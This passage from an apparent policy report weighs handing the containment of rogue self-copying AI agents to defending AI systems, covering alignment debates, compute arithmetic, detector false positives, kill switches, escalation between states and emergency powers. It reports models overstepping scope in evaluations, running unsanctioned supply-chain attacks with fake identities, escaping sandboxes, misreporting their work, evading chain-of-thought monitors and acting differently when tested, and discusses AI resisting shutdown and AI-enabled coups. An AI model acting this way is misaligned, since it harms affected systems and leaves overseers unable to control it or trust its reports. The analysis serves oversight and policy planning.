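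Dai illustrated the problem with chess. A person playing against a superhuman program can see that it is gaining better positions but has no idea how to respond. Theson's only remedy is to let another program choose every move solely to win, and to give up any preferences about how to win. In Dai's view, an AI that leaves long-term planning to its user is in that player's position when it faces an unaligned AI that plans better than any human.

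Christiano thought the user could leave the planning to the AI. A user who understands that rivals are gathering useful resources will want an AI that gathers them too. Such an AI could use everything an unaligned AI would know about gaining influence. Christiano called this "what alignment is supposed to give you", so he was describing what an AI could do if alignment succeeded. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can build such a system.

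How well aligned the defending AI must be depends a lot on what an owner's approval involves. Owners could use other AI systems to help them judge plans, which would let them approve some that are too subtle to follow unaided. Those systems would have to be trustworthy, and copies of the defending AI would probably miss whatever it missed.

Dai also worried that an AI that follows what its user would want on reflection might resist being switched off if it believed that the user, after more thought, would want it to continue. Christiano replied that people may want to insist on being able to correct the AI anyway, in case it is wrong about what they want. With an AI hunting rogue agents, this would sometimes mean stopping an operation that was about to succeed. The operators would have to accept that loss because they couldn't tell from the outside whether the AI was right, mistaken, or fooled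 by the rogue agent.

Dai's chess example fits some parts of the contest much better than others. In chess, the stronger player wins by choosing better moves. But when an agent is running on a rented server, the cloud company can switch the server off, and the agent can't turn it back on, however skilled it is. The defending AI needs the independence that worries Vermeer mainly when it has to outwit the agent on a machine that nobody on its side controls.

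### The price of restraint

Restraint has a simple price if effectiveness grows in proportion to compute. Let e be the share of its effectiveness that the defending AI keeps when it has to obey limits. The strength of the defence, which was (D × s × q) ÷ A, becomes

(D × s × q × e) ÷ A.

If restraint halves the AI's effectiveness, e is 0.5, and the defenders must double s, the share of their compute they assign to defence, to keep the same advantage. With 99 units of compute against the rogue agents' 1 and a four-month lead, assigning 1% to defence gives them an advantage of between 2.4 and 3.1 to 1 without restraint. Restraint cuts this to between 1.2 and 1.6 to 1, and assigning 2% restores it.

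Halving the defending AI's effectiveness would matter little against a rogue population of a more likely size. If the agents had 1,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI used 1% of its compute against them, OpenAI would still have almost nine times their strength after the halving, before counting any advantage in quality. The loss becomes serious if each unit of attack takes 50 units of defense to offset. In that case, the defenders would have to assign 16 to 20% of all their compute even without the halving, and between a third and two-fifths with it.

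Returns to compute may also diminish. Doubling the effect takes four times as much compute if effectiveness grows with the square root of compute, and sixteen times as much if it grows with the fourth root. The table shows what share of its compute a restrained defender must assign to match an unrestrained one that assigns 1%.

| Effectiveness left after restraint | Proportional returns | Square-root returns | Fourth-root returns |
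|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| A quarter | 4% | 16% | more than it has |
| A tenth | 10% | all of it | more than it has |

No experiment has measured which column applies to hunting rogue agents. Searching code for flaws probably belongs in a column near the left, at least at first, because many copies of an AI can search different parts at once.

More compute cannot make up for delay when people are the bottleneck. If a person must approve each removal, 100 reviewers who can each handle 40 cases a day will clear 4,000 machines a day. If the agents double daily, the reviewers fall behind once there are about 5,800 agents. More compute could help prepare the cases better, but raising the limit much would require more reviewers or permission to approve many similar removals at once. A modest slowdown can also turn success into failure, for example if the time the defender needs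 to remove half the agents rises from five days to ten while the agents double weekly.

Some tasks also require a minimum level of ability. The AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 43 hours and $429.

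If restraint lowers an AI's chance of success from 10% to 5% per attempt, the defender needs 45 attempts instead of 22 for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and can easily make the extra attempts. If restraint lowers the chance to zero, more attempts won't help. Sol's results suggest that running more copies of it would have been a poor substitute for Astra, though they don't prove that its chance was zero. A real target might have stopped Astra too, because the network had no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended.

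The kind of restraint therefore matters. An AI allowed to work only on one company's servers can still use all its ability there, but an operator who replaces it with a weaker model because that model is easier to trust risks falling below the threshold.

### How well models kept to their scope in 2026

A defending AI would have to persist with difficult tasks without exceeding its limits, and OpenAI had trouble combining the two in GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was done, but worse at staying within the limits users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in tests it sometimes continued without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of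 what it had done. OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it remained difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

The next version suggests that developers can make a model more capable without always making it less aligned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates it and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol as the company's most capable releases for security work, and finds them similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which is a serious fault when the operator can't see the machine the AI is working on.

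The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that unchanged scores mean falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. He accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

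The most worrying results come from the AI Security Institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model attacked open-source software outside the scope of its task. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. Clearer instructions helped, but even when they limited the model to listed local systems, it occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

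Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that the AI must ask before acting offers little protection if no human is there to answer.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also considers Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be right, because ordinary coding seldom gives a model reason to attack anybody, whereas the institute gave its models a security task. The institute also counted completed attacks, so Astra's greater skill may explain part of the gap. The institute's test is closer to the work a defending AI would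 do.

The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so 29.2% is a poor estimate of what ordinary customers would see. It is a better estimate for an AI that hunts rogue agents, because classifiers that stop a model from breaking into computers would also stop it from pursuing a rogue agent there. Operators would have to relax the classifiers, as OpenAI does for the approved users of its security models. However, the models may have noticed that the targets were simulated and behaved differently as a result. The institute thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

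Unclear instructions cause some unsanctioned actions. In the AI Security Institute's July tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while trying to reach a simulated target. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks in scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Better instructions are easy to write, but Astra's behaviour after the institute rewrote its instructions suggests that they are not enough.

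Anthropic's models have improved quickly on a similar measure. The company gave them more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) that it had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is also better at security work than Mythos 5.1. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled the earlier model's results in searching for flaws in Firefox. This is the best evidence so far that models can become more capable while also becoming less likely to break out of their limits.

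But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its true rate of misbehaviour is the measured rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. For Mythos 5.2, that would be about 6% if it recognised half of the tests, and 31% if it recognised nine in ten. Nobody knows what share it recognised, and a model may behave well in a test it recognises for the same reasons it behaves well elsewhere.

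Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in the company's security tests had made Anthropic less certain. The company rated the risk as low again for Mythos 5.2.

That rating does not show that a model is aligned enough to hunt rogue agents. It concerns catastrophes, and a hunter that damaged one computer in a thousand would be unacceptable even if it never caused one. The rating also depends partly on the safeguards around the model, and a hunter on a stranger's machine would have fewer of them. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, but considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The company is similarly cautious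 about stopping catastrophic harm from use outside Anthropic, although it thinks such harm is less likely than harm from internal use.

### Work for a system that is only partly trusted

A well-controlled model with imperfect goals can still do a large part of the defence, provided somebody can check its work before it affects anyone else's machine. Such a model is suited to searching for flaws, because engineers can discover a false report by running the supposed attack. A hidden weakness in a patch is more dangerous than a false report, so a different model and a person should review the code before the maintainers publish it.

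Flaws that the model finds but does not report are harder to catch. Operators can mix known flaws into the work and see how many it reports. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 published vulnerabilities and it found 89.6% of them. That rate gives a rough idea of what an honest effort would find. If the model reported a much smaller share of the flaws planted in a real project, operators would have reason to suspect it. However, a model that could tell which flaws were planted could report those to pass the check and still hide others.

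Such a model can also search transcripts and customer records, since it only needs to read them and report anything suspicious. A human investigator can correct a false accusation before anyone closes the customer's account, and a model from another developer may catch a rogue agent that the first one misses. The model can analyse a captured rogue agent on an isolated computer too. The agent might manipulate the model, but the model could do little harm as long as it had no power to act and people treated its conclusions with suspicion.

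Removing the agent through antivirus programs and automatic updates also requires little trust in the defending model when every infected machine needs the same treatment, because people can test the removal program that the model writes. That program has no goals and can't follow an argument, so the agent can't persuade it. The FBI took a similar approach when it used the PlugX malware's own delete command. This works less well against an agent that installs itself differently on each machine, because a person or an AI then has to make decisions during the removal.

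An AI that makes those decisions on other people's machines needs to meet all the requirements, because its operators may learn of a mistake too late to stop it. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to be offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, even though OpenAI owned the system and was watching it. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them, but a defending AI would need that access to pursue rogue agents across the internet.

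## The risks of handing containment to AI

A defending AI that follows every instruction can still do serious harm if the instruction is unwise or the AI has the wrong information. Suppose a government orders one to delete a rogue agent from every hospital in the country, but the AI's detector misidentifies the software that schedules surgeries as the agent. The AI would delete that software, and hundreds of hospitals might lose their schedules before anyone could stop it.

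### Decisions too fast for people to check

The usual way to supervise a dangerous system is to make it wait for a person's approval. A reviewer who handles 40 removals in an eight-hour day can spend 12 minutes on each. If rogue agents spread and the reviewer has to handle 2,000 a day, that falls to about 14 seconds. The reviewer will then probably approve nearly everything, which leaves the AI making the decisions even though a person still signs them.

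People can catch a lot when events move slowly enough. In the AI Security Institute's summer tests, one agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to win approval. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that a human maintainer rejected the code. When the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is fast for people, but a defending AI that changed 1,000 machines a minute would change 60,000 in an hour.

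Limiting how many machines the AI may change per hour limits the damage from a faulty removal program. If the limit is 1,000 machines an hour and operators need an hour to notice a fault and stop it, the program can reach only about 1,000 machines. The limit also slows the defence. Agents that double daily would spread faster than the AI could remove them once there were more than about 35,000. Operators could therefore start slowly and speed up as they learn more. If a removal program damages one machine in 1,000, trying it on 3,000 machines gives a 95% chance of damaging at least one, which should reveal the fault before the program reaches the rest.

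The AI could also have more freedom to take actions that are easy to undo. It might block a suspicious program's network connection for ten minutes without asking anyone, but need a person's approval before deleting the program. A ten-minute block would annoy most owners but harm few of them. Operators would still have to make exceptions for equipment such as hospital monitors.

### Legitimate agents mistaken for rogue ones

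Most of the agents that a detector flags will be legitimate because rogue agents are so rare. If 10 million agents are running and 1 in 10,000 is rogue, a detector that catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 990 rogue agents and 99,990 legitimate ones. A defending AI that deleted every flagged agent would destroy about 101 legitimate agents for each rogue one.

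In general, the chance that a flagged agent is rogue is

πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of all agents that are rogue, t is the share of rogue agents that the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate agents that it wrongly flags. Catching the last 1% of rogue agents would hardly change the result. To be right about half of the agents it flags, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. To be right 99% of the time, it would have to cut them to about 1 in a million.

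Security teams have long had this problem. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work by Axelsson, who called it the base-rate fallacy and showed that a 1% false-alarm rate would produce thousands of false alarms a day on a realistic network.

Existing tools are often much less accurate than the detector in the example. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) compared standard monitoring programs on computers that run AI agents. One, Falco, caught 43 of 55 attacks but raised an alarm in 21 of 60 runs of ordinary agent activity. Another, STIDE, caught all 55 but raised an alarm in 58 of the 60 ordinary runs.

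A capable model could take a second look at whatever the detector flags. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates security alerts, and found that it recognised 97.1% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper's figures for experienced human analysts are 85 to 90% and 70 to 80%. If the AI did equally well on the 100,980 flagged agents, it would label about 961 rogue agents and 26,600 legitimate ones as rogue. Only 3.5% of those labels would be correct, and 100 people who each reviewed 40 cases a day would need almost a week to check them.

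Examining behaviour more closely may not help, because a rogue agent and a legitimate one can do exactly the same things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns agents that employees run without their company's permission, built a "behavioural twin" for an agent. The twin ran the same script in the same way and differed only in the remote service it contacted. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither, while one that also checked the service's identity flagged only the agent. The paper argues that an agent's authorisation depends on identity and policy, which its behaviour doesn't reveal.

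The best safeguard is therefore to ask who is responsible for an agent before removing it. Companies could register their agents and give them credentials that a defender can check. A rogue agent might steal these credentials, and a hobbyist's unregistered agent would look suspicious, so in doubtful cases the defender would still need to contact the machine's owner, who may be slow to answer. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists delayed records, unclear delegation and legitimate changes in an agent's methods among the causes of false alarms. It also warns that plausible fake records may deceive a monitor. A rogue agent might fake records that implicate a hospital's own software, leading the defending AI to remove it.

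How sure the defender needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If p is the chance that an agent is rogue, H is the harm from leaving a rogue agent alone, and C is the harm from acting against a legitimate one, then acting is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C.

With p at 3.5%, H has to be about 28 times C. A ten-minute pause will often pass this test because it disrupts a legitimate owner so little, but deleting an agent that a business depends on usually won't.

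### Countermeasures that nobody can recall

If a defending AI runs only in its operator's data centre, the operator can switch it off. That no longer works once the AI has installed copies of itself, or of a simpler removal program, on other people's machines. If those copies have a fault, as the worm-hunting worm Welchia did, the operator needs another way to stop them.

A built-in kill switch would shut down Vermeer's digital vermin, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI could exploit it and because recovery may be a secondary concern while a rogue AI threatens humanity. Police have already exploited this kind of weakness in the PlugX malware, using its own delete command to remove it.

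Cryptography can make a kill switch harder to abuse. Each copy would carry a public key for checking that a stop command is genuine, while the operators would keep the private key needed to issue one. A rogue agent that took a copy apart would find only the public key. It could still steal the private key from the operators or prevent a stop command from arriving.

To make theft harder, the operators could divide the private key among five officials so that any three could issue the command. If each part has an independent 10% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves obtain at least three is about 0.9%. If each official also has an independent 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency, the chance that fewer than three are available is about 0.9% too. A single official with the whole key would have a 10% chance of each failure. The five officials should not all rely on the same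 security software, though, because one flaw might expose every part of the key.

Copies could also shut themselves down unless they received a signed renewal every day. Operators could then stop any copy within a day by withholding its renewal, even if the rogue agent blocked every message. But the agent could disable the whole defence by cutting the copies' connection to their operators for a day. In the catastrophe that Vermeer imagines, operators might reasonably prefer copies that keep running. Against a ransomware agent, automatic expiry seems the better choice, because the agent's return would do less damage than a faulty program that nobody could stop.

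Whatever the design, a stop command has to reach everything the AI has set in motion. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main program confirms the order, but an agent it had given some of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. This can happen even if no part of the system is disloyal. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost their access and stopped acting. It also recommends testing agents in teams, since a test of one agent may miss what several can do together.

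### Clean-ups that look like attacks

To remove a rogue agent from a foreign computer without permission, a defending AI must break in, stay there and run its own code. A spy or a saboteur does the same, and the computer's owner has no reliable way to tell the defending AI from either.

Mistaking containment for sabotage is most dangerous where states already expect sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If Chinese officials who expected this found American code in a data centre that trains Chinese models, they might not believe that it was only hunting a rogue agent. They might be right to doubt it, because a program with that much access could also sabotage the training.

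Automation could make the misunderstanding worse. An American defensive AI in a Chinese data centre would match most descriptions of a rogue agent, so a Chinese defensive AI might attack it. The American system could mistake the attack for resistance from the agent it was hunting and send more copies. Both systems would be following their instructions, and the exchange could grow for some time before an official in either country knew about it. The digital-rights organisation EFF warned of a similar danger in military AI, where it thought interactions between opposing nations' automated systems would be extremely complex and impossible to model, and could start or escalate a conflict by accident.

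The safest way to clean another country's machines is to let that country do it. The defender can send its authorities the evidence and the removal program, much as French police shared their method of removing PlugX. If they refuse, the defender can still block traffic from the infected machines on its own networks. Vermeer warns against unannounced nuclear pulses because a state needs to communicate with others and signal its intentions credibly. The same warning applies to software on a smaller scale. Hendrycks and colleagues favour states telling rivals in advance how they would escalate, so that an intrusion is less likely to start a larger conflict than anyone wanted.

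Two other proposals would reduce the pressure to act abroad. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. Both papers are mainly about rivalry between states, but resilience also matters for rogue agents, because a country whose power stations can survive an attack by them has more time to ask permission before it enters anyone else's computers.

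### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gives some idea of the orders a defending AI might receive in such a crisis. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025 and published the results that October. Each run simulated a meeting of the principals of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The four runs had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

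In the first half, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and that the United States should then move to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, and wrongly blaming China could have started a war with the country whose help it needed most.

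Participants identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They would strengthen defences around essential infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

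The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents' motive was unknown. Every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many participants thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

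Participants disagreed most clearly about the public's role. Some wanted something like civil defence, in which people might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The two groups that discussed the question agreed only that the government would need to communicate well, whatever it decided.

Participants lacked mainly the means for a limited response. They had no quick way to learn who owned an agent or whether someone had launched it deliberately. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. They wanted communications that a rogue agent could not compromise, backups for essential services, rules of engagement for this new kind of opponent, and a back channel to China that both governments had used before the crisis. In two runs, participants also raised security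 and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many products.

RAND invented the attack and gave participants no working defence to try, so the exercise is weak evidence about which measures would succeed, but better evidence about what officials might ask for. Participants had poor information and knew more attacks were possible. They chose broad measures partly because nobody had prepared narrow ones, and an obedient defending AI would carry out a broad order very quickly.

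### Power over everyone's machines

A system that can find and delete a rogue agent on any computer can also read an opposition party's email, erase a newspaper's archive or shut down a bank. Its obedience is no safeguard if the person giving the orders wants those things done. An aligned defending AI could then be more dangerous than an unreliable one, which might refuse or bungle the job. The aligned AI would carry it out unless its developers had trained it to reject such orders.

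Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the wider problem in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They argue that advanced AI could let someone seize power without the many helpers this takes today, such as soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to take part. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them, or a developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal. A small group might also keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons development and strategic planning to itself.

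A defending AI would give its commanders this kind of exclusive access. To hunt rogue agents, they would need excellent hacking tools and permission to use them widely, and they could keep many operations secret on the grounds that publicity would warn the agents. They would not have to plan a coup from the start. A government might first remove rogue agents, then programs that help them hide, and then privacy software that criminals also use.

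An emergency mandate that lasts until the threat is over may never end, because new rogue agents would probably keep being launched from published weights.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable ones among several parties, and buying AI for critical government work from independent suppliers. A court could then use another company's model to examine what the police's defensive AI had done. Spreading access this way would weaken the monopoly, but it would also put powerful tools in more hands and give criminals more places to steal them from.

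### Limits on the defender's mandate

Governments have some experience of limiting emergency powers. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an article from October 2026, notes that many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Those laws often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The article recommends that states decide now what would count as an AI emergency, what officials could do in one and how long their powers would last. Under its proposal, neither public anxiety nor a developer's internal warning without independent scrutiny would be enough to trigger those powers.

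A suitable trigger for a defending AI might be confirmation by two independent laboratories that a self-copying agent is on at least 1,000 machines. An objective trigger makes it harder to invent an emergency, but a patient agent could avoid setting it off by staying on 900 machines. Officials would still need ordinary police powers for threats below the threshold.

The FBI's warrants against PlugX are an example of authority limited in scope and time. The operation still lasted a long time, but the FBI had to go back to a judge each time a warrant expired. Pennsylvania voters added a similar limit to their state constitution in 2021, capping emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

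Shared command would prevent one person or government from using the system alone. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online post, proposes reciprocal kill switches that would let the United States and China each stop the other's AI systems. An international agency would verify the arrangement. Each country would have to trust the other not to use the switch during a trade dispute or a war. A less ambitious version would divide the key for a joint clean-up among the countries whose machines the clean-up could enter, so that none of them had to give up control of its other systems.

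Outside auditors need records that the defending AI's operators cannot alter. Eurasia Review proposes that independent records confirm whether an order to withdraw the AI's authority has worked, and that operators show they can keep essential functions going without it. A government that can no longer protect its networks without the AI will be reluctant to suspend it, even after an abuse. An audit can give the owner of a deleted file evidence for a claim and give a judge a reason to refuse the next warrant, though it can't restore the file.

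These arrangements settle who may give an order, but carrying it out can be a separate problem. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know where the AI was running, and the law is unclear about who could enforce a shutdown. Backup power had also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. It could do the same for a misused defending AI, so whoever has authority to stop that AI needs a tested way to do it.

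Official guidance in the United States is still voluntary. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that three federal agencies published ten practices on 20 October for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue agents. Organisations that follow them should be better prepared, but voluntary practices cannot authorise anyone to enter another organisation's machines or bind an official who orders such entry.

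### The risk of refusing to delegate

Waiting for people can also be dangerous if the rogue agents act at machine speed. In every run of the RAND exercise, some participants argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences.

The strength of this argument depends on how fast the agents spread. Suppose officials need 12 hours to approve a response. Agents that double every 1.6 days, the average pace of the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, would grow in number by about a quarter in that time, and officials could accept the delay. The delay would be too long for agents that double every 2.4 hours, which is the pace that the copying tests by Air and colleagues would imply if suitable targets were easy to find. At that pace, 1,000 agents would become 32,000 in 12 hours.

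Even then, the AI need not be allowed to do everything. At companies that had agreed beforehand, it could isolate suspected machines for a few hours while people decided which agents to delete. This would interrupt some legitimate work, and might interrupt a great deal if the detector were poor. But the agents on those machines would stop spreading during the isolation, and the companies could restore the connections afterwards.

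A government that has no plan for handing containment to AI may still do so once an attack has begun, when it has little time to set limits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several American states restricted their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them.
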